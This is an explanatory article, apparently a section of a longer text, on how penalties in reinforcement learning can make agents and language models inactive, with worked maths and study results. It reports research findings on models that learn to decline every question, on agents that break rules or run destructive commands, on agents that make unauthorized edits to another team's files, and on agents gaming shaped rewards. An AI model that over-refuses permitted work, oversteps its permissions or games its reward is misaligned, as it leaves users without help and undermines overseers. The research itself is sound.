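With a target of 5 percent and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. The agent can't stay idle indefinitely, because λ keeps falling until some other action becomes worthwhile. The new weight also affects the agent's next choice, without the delay of retraining a policy.

The guarantee depends on the fallback never causing a loss. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the fallback. Such a weight exists if there are finitely many situations and actions and every other action has a penalty above zero. Once λ passes λ̄, the losses stop and λ comes down again, so it can never go more than one step, η, above λ̄. Since λ is its starting value plus η times the accumulated excess losses, that excess is limited too. After n steps,

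average loss ≤ target + ((λ̄ − starting λ)/η + 1)/n

If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and λ̄ is 1, the last term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. With a 5 percent target, the average loss is therefore at most 16 percent after 100 steps and about 6 percent after 1,000. If the system learns of each loss up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

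If the fallback caused a loss 10 percent of the time, no value of λ could meet a 5 percent target. The weight would keep growing until the agent always chose the fallback, and losses would still occur at twice the permitted rate. A car on a winding road is an extreme case, because doing nothing would lead to a crash.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options, each for a different ethical concern. The games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback was the available action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss, which made the fallback safe by definition. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

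| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violations stayed close to the targets. Stricter targets led to higher weights: λ peaked at 0.82 on average for the 5 percent target and 0.49 for the 15 percent target. At 15 percent, the agent committed far fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. Violations also stayed near their targets in a second experiment, with a coding agent.

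The game is a fairly easy test for a method that relies on a fallback, because always taking the least harmful action still earned about 65 percent of the unpenalised agent's reward. An idle delivery robot, by contrast, earns nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations in separate calls, so any kind of violation it failed to detect would be missing from both the updates and the results.

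The method controls an average, so it has the same weakness as the agent that was reckless in 19 rounds out of 20. It raises λ only after a loss and lowers it again when nothing goes wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

The less harm the overseers notice, the higher λ has to be. Suppose a harmful action is worth at most 6 points more to the agent than the fallback. If every harmful action gets a penalty of at least 3, a weight of 2 is enough to block them all. If the overseers barely notice the harm and the penalty may be as low as 0.3, the weight has to be 20. At that weight, the agent will take a harmless action with a penalty of 0.5 only if it is worth over 10 points more than the fallback, which is impossible on the ten-point scale the agent used in the games. Better overseers would therefore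 help more than further tuning of λ.

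## Learning by trial and error under a penalty

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. If each mistake brings a penalty, the agent may stop acting before it is good enough at its task to earn any reward.

### How a trap in training forms

Suppose the delivery robot chooses each day between going out and staying in the depot. Staying scores 0. A trip earns 10 if it succeeds and incurs a penalty of 10 if it ends in a crash. At first only 10 percent of trips succeed, but each trip raises the success rate by one percentage point, up to 90 percent. After n trips, with n no higher than 80, the next one scores on average

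10 × (0.1 + 0.01n) − 10 × (0.9 − 0.01n) = 0.2n − 8

The first trip therefore scores −8, the 41st breaks even, and every trip from the 81st onward scores 8. After 81 trips the gains have made up for the losses, so a robot that will work for years should go out from the start.

A simple learner tracks each action's average score and picks the action with the higher average. Its first trip probably ends in a crash, after which it never leaves the depot again. Designers guard against this by making the learner choose at random now and then. If the robot goes out on 5 percent of days whatever its averages, it needs about 1,600 days to complete 81 trips and bring the average for going out back to zero. But designers often reduce the random choices as training goes on. If the 5 percent halves every 200 days, the robot will only ever make about 20 more trips, and it needs 40 before going out becomes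 worthwhile.

With a penalty of P instead of 10, a beginner's trip scores 1 − 0.9P on average and an expert's scores 9 − 0.1P. Below a penalty of about 1.1, even the first trip is worth making. Above 90, inaction is optimal even for an expert. Between 1.1 and 90, trips are worthwhile for a robot that has learned to make them, but a robot that hasn't may never discover this.

The same thing happens to people, and psychologists call it the *hot stove effect*. A learner that avoids whatever went badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the things it overrates, but not its underestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that merely trying an action less often after bad results can produce the effect. Suppose an action scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first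 two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. Its final estimate is −0.14 on average, and 59 percent of such learners end with an estimate below zero. In this example the bias is proportional to the standard deviation, which a heavy penalty for occasional crashes increases. More samples would eventually remove the bias, but the robot in the depot has stopped collecting them.

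### Why the learner does not recover

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of keeping an average for each action. After each run, a *policy-gradient* algorithm makes the actions it took more likely if the return was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the return. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so a robot that scores 0 in the depot every day never learns to act differently.

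Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied this problem in *Zero Collapse* with a simulated bidder in repeated auctions. Bids above 5 won and cost money, while lower bids won nothing and cost nothing. The bidder started with bids of around 10, so it had plenty of wins to learn from. The lowest winning bids were the most profitable, so the best policy was right next to bids that returned nothing. With an algorithm that learns value estimates as well as a policy, all three training runs at one learning rate improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run, but some runs of the first algorithm still collapsed. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a related collapse in language models that can decline to answer.

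In the invisible-path experiment of Malegaonkar and colleagues, a tiny penalty reduced every network's success to zero. For the last 80 percent of training, the typical run lasted the full 128 steps and never left the path. The trapped agents still moved at random, but only among squares where they had never incurred a penalty. The smaller of the two exploration bonuses was only 0.3 times the penalty per step, yet it freed the best network as well as the larger one did. The bonus therefore didn't have to outweigh the penalty to keep the agent from settling into this behavior.

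Malegaonkar and colleagues also penalized every move in a second task, where the agent had to remember an object and turn the matching way at a junction. Success rates stayed close to those without the penalty. The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks to the second having no place where the agent could avoid the penalty indefinitely.

Exploration bonuses can lower performance when agents don't need them. When the researchers instead rewarded each correct step along the invisible path, which made a bonus unnecessary, adding the larger bonus lowered the success of four of the five networks with a memory.

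### Collision penalties in simulated robots

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target while avoiding a round obstacle. A run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the arm hit something. The arm earned 2 points for each step it spent within 3 centimetres of the target, so a perfect run earned nearly 400.

With a collision penalty of 20, equal to the reward for only ten steps at the target, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it had fewer collisions but stayed near its starting position instead of moving to the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the arm had half as many collisions at 200.

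Pham and colleagues call staying near the start the optimal strategy with a penalty of 1,000, but they also say that the penalty discouraged exploration, which better fits an arm that got stuck in a poor strategy during training. Even an arm that earned 400 in every run without a collision would gain from moving only if it collided in fewer than about 30 percent of runs. Early in training, the arm probably collided more often than that. A skilled policy would probably have done much better than staying put, because the arm could observe both the target and the obstacle. Their remedy was a safety filter, which let the arm explore without hitting anything.

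In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) trained simulated pedestrians to walk to their goals without bumping into one another. With 12 pedestrians crossing a circle, a collision penalty of about 0.05 worked best, and the pedestrians reached their goals less reliably when the penalty was much higher or lower. With 50 pedestrians where two corridors cross, a penalty of 20 left most of them standing still. The group used less energy at this penalty than at any other, so a researcher who looked only at energy would have judged this the best result.

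It's hard to be sure why they stood still. In the paper's main comparisons, a pedestrian loses about 1 point for every step it stands still, because it isn't walking at a comfortable speed. If the same penalty applied here, one step of contact was as bad as 20 steps of standing. A pedestrian that walked to its goal with a single brief bump would then have scored better than one that stood until time ran out, so the crowd would have been in a training trap.

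The same paper describes a case in which standing still really is best, where the reward is minus the energy a pedestrian uses and future rewards are discounted. By the paper's formula, walking 8 metres at 1.33 metres per second takes about 27 joules per kilogram of body mass, and standing for the whole time limit of 17 seconds takes about 37, so without discounting the pedestrian should walk. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the totals become about 19 for walking and 16 for standing, and no other walking speed beats standing still.

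Some designers respond to freezing by rewarding movement. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to escape dead ends, with a penalty of 100 for a collision, 500 for a crash, and a small reward at every step for driving or turning. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot often rotated in place until time ran out. A penalty for staying in the same small area for more than three steps helped it leave such local minima. These additions change the objective, and an agent can collect a reward for movement by moving aimlessly.

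### Continuing after a collision

Most training programs for robot navigation end the run at the first collision and put the robot in a new scene, so the robot gets little practice in the places where it most needs it. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only this rule and kept the penalty the same. Their program reset the scene only after a set number of collisions. Until then, the robot carried on from where it had hit the obstacle.

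The algorithm still treated every collision as the end of a run when it estimated values. Otherwise, rewards that the robot earned after bouncing off a wall would have offset the penalty for hitting it. In the tests, any collision counted as failure.

With a limit of two collisions, the robot needed at least 36.7 percent fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50, 70 and 80 percent than with immediate resets. Its final success rate was 96 percent instead of 93 in the training scene, and 80 percent instead of 74 in an unfamiliar one. With a limit of 50, it did worse than with immediate resets throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot stuck against a wall fills its memory with nearly identical failures.

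*SEA-Nav* (2026) gradually tightens the rule on collisions while training a four-legged robot. Early in training, collisions rarely end a run, so the robot can explore and find its goal. As it gets better at reaching the goal, collisions end runs more often, and the program then restarts the robot close to where it failed.

Ending the run at a collision can also encourage collisions. If each step reduces the total reward, a crash prevents further reductions. This may be why Pham and colleagues' robot arm sometimes hit the obstacle to start a new run when the collision penalty was only 20.

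### A repulsive field in the reward

A collision penalty also gives a robot no reason to keep its distance from an obstacle, even if it has learned to avoid every trap. The penalty is zero everywhere outside the obstacle, whether the robot passes one millimetre away or ten centimetres away. If longer paths receive less reward, the best policy is to skim the obstacle's surface. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tests whether a repulsive field like Khatib's could correct this.

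A simulated robot arm had to reach targets behind two round pillars. The pillars had the same nominal positions in every run, apart from a random drift of up to 15 millimetres, but the arm couldn't observe them. It learned about them only through its reward. It lost points for its distance from the target, plus 0.05 for each step and 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, and it earned 5 for reaching the target. It could pass through a pillar without ending the run, because in early trials where collisions did end the run, the arm without the field came to collide every time. To this reward Hao added a penalty per step for being near a pillar:

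field penalty = 1.5 × (1 − d/8)² when d is less than 8, and 0 beyond

Here d is the distance to the pillar's surface in centimetres. A step taken 1 centimetre away incurs a penalty of about 1.15, and a step taken 4.8 centimetres away incurs about 0.24.

Hao trained the arm with pillars of radius 3 centimetres and then tested it, without further training, with pillars of up to 5.5 centimetres. Safe success means reaching the target without touching a pillar:

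| Reward | Clearance in training | Safe success, 3 cm | 4 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No field, collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| No field, collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| No field, collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Field, collision penalty 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the collision penalty to 25 times its original value made almost no difference, and raising it to 50 times helped in only a few of the ten training runs. A higher collision penalty doesn't change the ranking of paths that miss the pillars. The field does change that ranking, and it produced a wide margin in all 30 training runs, though it made the arm's path about 19 percent longer (0.57 metres instead of 0.48).

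The arm couldn't observe the pillars' size, so it did not adapt to larger ones. Without the field, its average path came within 39.6 millimetres of a pillar's centre, so a pillar with a radius of 40 millimetres was already in the way. With the field, the distance was 77.9 millimetres, which cleared the largest pillars by 22.9 millimetres.

The field has its own weight, which designers can set too high. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 3 almost eliminated collisions, but 3 of 10 training runs produced an arm that hardly ever reached its target. Even at the normal weight, two other learning algorithms each failed to learn the task in 2 of 20 runs. None of the comparison runs without the field appears to have failed in this way, so although the field makes the arm safer, it probably also makes training more likely to get stuck.

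### Why the field did not trap the arm

A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return over the whole run, so the arm can take a few penalized steps beside a pillar to reach a target beyond it. Khatib's robot, by contrast, follows the slope at its present position.

But Hao's experiment posed little difficulty for the learner. Hao also used a Khatib-style field to steer the arm directly, with full knowledge of the pillars. This planner never collided and reached 90 percent of the targets at every pillar size. It also reached 90 percent with the repulsion switched off, when it moved straight through the pillars, so the repulsion did not cause the misses. By the curvature rule, a round pillar on its own doesn't trap a robot.

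A U-shaped obstacle would be a harder test. In *Multi-UAV Formation Cooperative Obstacle Avoidance and Adaptive Shape Deformation Control* (2026), a plain potential field led a simulated group of drones into the first of several small U-shaped obstacles, and they never got out. A learner there would have to move away from its goal, past walls that add to its penalty, before it found a way around. If it stopped exploring before then, training would produce a policy that still gets stuck in the obstacle. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a small sideways force to its field to reduce the risk of local minima.

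Hao's results also depend on the fixed layout, because an arm that can't observe the pillars could not avoid them if they were moved. The simulation checked only the arm's tip for collisions, and a real arm, unlike the simulated one, could not pass through a pillar.

### Guiding the learner without changing the best policy

Hao's field deliberately changes which policy is best. In other cases, a designer wants extra rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Rewarding each step toward the goal can change it. In an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, each move earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, one move forward and one move back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain without limit by going back and forth. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode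 in circles because it earned a reward for riding toward its goal and lost nothing for riding away.

Hao's reward had a similar term, which added 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted nothing for retreat. It did no harm, because moving 5 centimetres forward and back earns 0.05 points but loses at least 0.10 for the two steps.

The general solution is to take back on the return trip whatever the agent gained on the way out. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which can be any number for each state s, and for a move from s to s′ adds

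γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the choice of Φ. Over a path of three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If the path ends at the goal and Φ is 0 there, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from s₀.

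Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three moves by passing a square next to a pillar, or in five moves by a detour. Each move costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the short route scores −2.71 and the detour −4.10. A plain proximity cost of 4 for stepping onto the square next to the pillar on the first move lowers the short route to −6.71, which makes the detour the better choice. If Φ is instead −4 on that square and 0 everywhere else, stepping onto the square adds 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. Stepping off it adds 4, which counts as 3.6 because it comes one move later. The two amounts cancel, so the short route still scores −2.71 and remains the better choice.

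The proof for the general case uses the same cancellation. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. A designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to rule that out.

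Shaping helps most when Φ is close to the value function. On the grid with the U-shaped wall, if Φ is minus the number on each square and there is no discount, a move from 11 to 10 scores −1 − 10 + 11 = 0, and a move back scores −1 − 11 + 10 = −2. The agent finds out at once which move is right, even though that move increases its straight-line distance from the goal. In practice the designer has only a rough estimate of the value function, but Ng and colleagues found that this can also shorten learning considerably.

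A bad estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates. A potential that is low near obstacles therefore gives those places low initial estimates, and the learner can correct them only by going there.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can help a learner escape a trap during training but can't help when the best policy is to do nothing. It would also remove the distance that Hao's arm learned to keep from the pillars. If the penalty were in potential form, the arm would regain the reward it lost approaching a pillar when it moved away, and the path that skims the surface would again score best.

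## Language models trained with penalties for errors and rule violations

Declining to answer a question is a language model's equivalent of staying in the depot, though sometimes it is the right choice. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that language models invent facts partly because most tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They proposed penalising errors. A common scoring rule of this kind gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts λ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining.

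If the model would be right with probability q, answering scores on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive only if

q > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50 percent for λ = 1, about 82 percent for λ = 4.5 and 90 percent for λ = 9. It is the earlier condition for attempting a risky task, solved for the success rate. A designer can choose the threshold and set λ to match. The best policy is then to answer every question for which the chance of a correct answer is above the threshold and decline the rest.

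*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, by Xujun Che, Yuchen Yuan and colleagues, shows that training with this rule can instead produce a model that declines every question, even those it would almost always get right.

### Why the model stops answering

Suppose that 80 percent of the training questions are hard ones, which the model gets right 25 percent of the time, and the rest are easy ones, which it gets right 95 percent of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.125 on average and answering an easy one scores 0.725. Per question, the possible policies score

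answer everything = −2.355

decline everything = 0

answer only the easy questions = 0.145

Declining everything is not the best policy, but it brings most of the available improvement.

We can describe the model's choice with a *gate*, a number v that sets the probability of answering:

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

At v = 2 the model answers 88 percent of the time, at v = −5 about 0.7 percent, and at v = −10 about once in 22,000 tries. If answering a question is worth m points on average, the question contributes σ(v) × m to the score. Training moves v in proportion to the slope of that score:

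push from the reward = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m

The factor multiplying m is 0.25 at v = 0 but only 0.000045 at v = −10. A model that hardly ever answers receives very few scores it could learn from, like the robot that has stopped leaving its depot.

Developers usually add a term that is supposed to keep the model from drifting too far. This *KL anchor* subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. If the original model answers with probability p₀ and the trained one with probability p, the divergence at the gate is

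KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Its slope with respect to v is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × (v − v₀), where v₀ is the original gate value. Altogether,

push on v = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Inside the brackets, the anchor's pull grows with the distance from v₀, like a spring's. But the factor in front multiplies both the anchor's pull and the reward's push, and it shrinks much faster than the distance grows. With v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01, the resulting pull is 0.005 at v = 0 and about 900 times weaker at v = −10. The total penalty for drifting is also limited. A model that goes from answering 88 percent of questions to answering none loses only about 0.02 points to the anchor, while it gains about 2 points by avoiding errors.

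Che and colleagues point out that if we swap the two models in the formula, the penalty for never answering becomes infinite, and the answer rate settles at a level proportional to β instead of continuing to fall. Standard language model training uses the unswapped formula.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

A weak push alone doesn't cause the wrong decision. If every question had its own gate, the easy questions would have a positive m and their gates would open, even if slowly. Che and colleagues prove that if β is small enough, separate gates lead to the right decision on every question that isn't exactly at the threshold.

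But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose the gate is

v = baseline + weight × confidence signal

where the confidence signal is something inside the model that tends to be higher when it knows the answer. The push on the baseline is an average over all the questions. If every gate starts at v = 2, that average is 0.105 × (−2.355), or about −0.25. The baseline therefore falls, and the gates for the easy questions close along with the others. To answer only the easy questions, the model has to learn a large enough weight on the confidence signal. By the time the baseline has fallen, however, the weight gets almost no push either.

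Meanwhile, the average reward rises. When answers are rare, the answer rate p falls at a speed of about 2.355 × p², so after a training time t it is roughly 1/(2.355t). The average reward is then about

−2.355 × p ≈ −1/t

This is −0.1 at t = 10, −0.01 at t = 100 and −0.001 at t = 1,000. On a graph it looks like steady progress that levels off near zero, and the best possible score of 0.145 is only slightly higher. A designer would notice the problem sooner by plotting how often the model answers questions it can answer.

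Some common training methods also cancel the designer's choice of λ. GRPO, for example, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose λ = 4.5 and a group of 16 contains 15 refusals and one wrong answer. The average is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so the wrong answer counts as −3.87. A correct answer in its place would count as +3.87, so the model trains as if λ were 1. Once the model averages fewer than about one answer per group, GRPO therefore pushes it to answer questions that it gets right more than 50 percent of the time, although λ = 4.5 was meant to set that threshold at 82 percent.

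### Runs on real models

Che and colleagues tested this on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions and a threshold of 82 percent. The mixture was like the one in our example. Four-fifths of the training questions were ones the model got right 15 to 35 percent of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90 percent of the time. Each response had to start with a single symbol for either answering or declining, so the researchers could read the answer probability directly.

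They then measured that probability on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In the smaller model, the median fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less after ten training steps in all three runs, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model had not lost its knowledge, since it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In each run, between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions passed a strict statistical test showing that the model's accuracy stayed above the threshold at every checkpoint.

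For comparison, the researchers repeated the three runs but kept the scores on hard questions from affecting the training, while leaving the anchor in place for those questions. The median answer probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the scores on the hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the comparison runs, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

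The larger model was more cautious from the start. With the option to decline, it answered only 51 percent of the questions it could answer, compared with 91 percent without the option. Its answer probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model started answering again, and the median returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions. In the comparison run, the median rose from about 0.55 to 0.93 within ten steps.

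The late escape fits a trap in training. Declining everything was never the best policy under the objective, but the slope leading away from it was extremely slight, like the nearly flat parts of a navigation function. According to the theory, the weight on the confidence signal grows only logarithmically with training time during the collapse. A model that needs a slightly larger weight may therefore need many times as many steps, which could be why the smaller model never escaped. However, the evidence for an escape comes from a single run.

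### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues repair the problem by taking the option to decline out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's score is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

If the answer is right with probability q, the slope of the average score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. The slope stays large even when the model reports 0. If it gets the question right 95 percent of the time, the slope at 0 is 1.9, so raising the report increases the average score. After training, a rule shows the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). A designer who later wants a stricter threshold can raise λ without retraining the model.

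The term 2Y rewards correct answers. Without it, a model that reported its confidence with perfect accuracy would score 1 − q(1 − q) on average, where q is its chance of answering correctly. It would score 0.79 on a question it gets right 30 percent of the time and 1 on a question it always gets wrong, so it could raise its score by becoming worse at hard questions. With the term, the two scores are 1.39 and 1. The researchers prove that any weight above 1 on correctness removes the incentive to get worse.

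They trained the smaller model this way on the same mixture. Its confidence then exceeded the threshold on about 80 percent of the questions it was good at, up from 47 percent. Accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. In the one run with the larger model, confidence exceeded the threshold on 98 percent of those questions after training, and accuracy reached 94 percent.

In these runs, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state. Nobody has yet shown that the repair works when the model states its confidence in words. That may be harder, because other research has found that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than its chance of being right.

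### When error penalties have worked

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a limited set of gate parameters, and the model can learn to decline. In the part of their theory that Che and colleagues can prove, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. Their simulated population had an average accuracy of 55 percent. It collapsed at λ = 4.5, where the threshold is 82 percent, but not at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50 percent.

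The proofs don't cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters also produce the answers, but the experiments show the collapse there too. The experiments used one family of small models, short questions, a mixture built to lose points, and a single symbol for declining. A model that can decline in its own words might behave differently.

Two earlier projects, TruthRL and TIAR, trained models with λ = 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question probably didn't lose points on those projects' training sets. That won't be true of every set of questions. On a difficult public test that used the same scoring in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

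More recent experiments are consistent with this explanation. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained two Qwen3 models on a puzzle in which they had to combine four, six or eight numbers to reach a target. The score was +1 for a correct solution, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Before training, the models already solved about 60 percent of the puzzles, so attempting every puzzle gained at least 0.19 points per puzzle. Neither model collapsed into refusal:

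| Training | 8B: correct | declined | wrong | 14B: correct | declined | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| Penalty for errors | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 68.2% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| Penalty and refusal examples | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 0.3% |

With the penalty alone, the larger model learned to decline most of the puzzles it couldn't solve. The smaller one almost stopped declining, so it too was in a trap in training, this time because it hadn't discovered the benefit of declining. Guan and colleagues attribute such failures to the models rarely declining during practice, which left them few chances to learn that declining scores higher than a wrong answer. For every wrong solution, they therefore added a second version, scored 0, with the same reasoning but ending in a refusal and a short summary of what the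 model had tried. The smaller model then declined 37 percent of the puzzles and was wrong on only 2 percent.

Training on examples of refusal can also make a model refuse too often. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on correct solutions and suitable refusals, it did well on the number puzzles, but it refused 95 percent of a set of Sudoku puzzles and solved none. It had solved 47 percent before. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports a similar effect in a small model that learned to call software tools from public training data. Refusals in that data cut its score on part of a standard test from 88.0 to 31.4, and filtering them out brought it back to 84.8. Neither model had been penalized for mistakes, so a model that declines too often may have learned to do so from examples.

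### Penalising rule violations

An agent can often finish a task without breaking any rules, whereas even an expert gets some questions wrong. *RLVP*, by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, is about rules that an agent can follow and still finish its task, such as calling customers only during business hours and completing a bank's authentication steps. An agent that follows them all incurs no penalty, so as long as finishing the task earns a reward, finishing it without a violation scores higher than doing nothing, however large the penalty weight is.

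In one method, a program checks each action against the rules as the agent works. It subtracts λ from the training signal for an action that breaks a rule and adds β for an action that meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. A separate reward depends on whether the agent completes the task.

Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The agents had to check certain conditions before acting, read data before changing it, and avoid repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents rewarded only for completing the task learned to complete it but broke rules in nearly every run. With the full method, nearly every run was free of violations and the success rate stayed high. This held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

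The researchers also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task completion was low both with the penalty (10 percent) and without it (12 percent), and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The result shows that a penalty can make an agent less destructive without making it passive, but not whether the penalty would slow down an agent that is good at these tasks.

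### Two causes of inaction in RLVP

When Li and Shi kept the penalty but removed the reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*, but inaction is optimal here. An agent that completes the task without breaking a rule scores zero, the same as one that does nothing, so more exploration wouldn't help.

Training can trap an agent in inaction even when success is rewarded. Like GRPO, the method compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and the agent breaks one rule in six of them and does nothing in the other two. The reward for success is the same for all eight, so it cancels out. The average penalty is 0.75λ, so the two idle attempts score 0.75λ above average, and training makes idling more likely. Completing the task is still the best policy, but the agent has no successful attempts to learn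 from. Practice on easier tasks or a few demonstrations could get it out of the trap.

Li and Shi give four rules for avoiding inaction:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main incentive, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent does it.
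- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the agent should take instead.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the right action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and choose a target that it can't satisfy by a trick.

Some of the experiments test these rules directly. Without the credits and the examples, training no longer reliably produced agents that both completed the tasks and followed the rules. In another test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the system would report success without writing anything. The agent never read the access file on its own, so it never earned the credit for doing so, and every method that relied only on rewards ended with no successes. A single demonstration raised the success rate on new tasks to 100 percent.

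Credits can also lead to too much activity. Li and Shi found that keeping the credits and penalties after the agent had learned the rules made its runs unnecessarily long, so they phase both out. In a test on software bugs that were too hard for the agent, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per run to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still fixed essentially none of the bugs. A designer who measures only activity could mistake this for success. Part of the increase was to be expected, because the agent earned credits for running tests and editing files.

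### Less harm, but also less help

A penalty can also make agents less willing to help each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of AI agents separate programming tasks in a shared collection of files. One agent's task required a change to a file the other owned. The agents had instructions to send such changes to a reviewer, who was unavailable. The file's owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. In the tasks used to test the penalty, the most obvious version of the change broke a service belonging to an absent third team, but there was always a safe version.

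With no penalty, the owners did the favour in 77.5 percent of tasks, and 43.9 percent of those favours harmed the absent team. With a penalty for harmful favours, the harmful share fell to 24.1 percent, but the owners did favours in only 70.5 percent of tasks. The success rate of the agents who needed the change also fell to 70.5 percent.

The researchers also tried feedback in place of a penalty. In one version, an automatic check reported errors in the absent team's service, along with all the files that the agents had edited in the last round. In the other, it identified the exact edit that had caused the error. Each condition covered 200 tasks, so we can convert the percentages into numbers of favours:

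| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Errors and edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Errors and their exact cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty reduced harmful favours slightly more than either kind of feedback did. But feedback on the exact cause led to 31 more safe favours than the penalty, with only two more harmful ones. A penalty signals that a favour was bad, and the agent can respond by choosing a safer edit or by no longer helping. Knowing the cause makes it easier to choose the safer edit.

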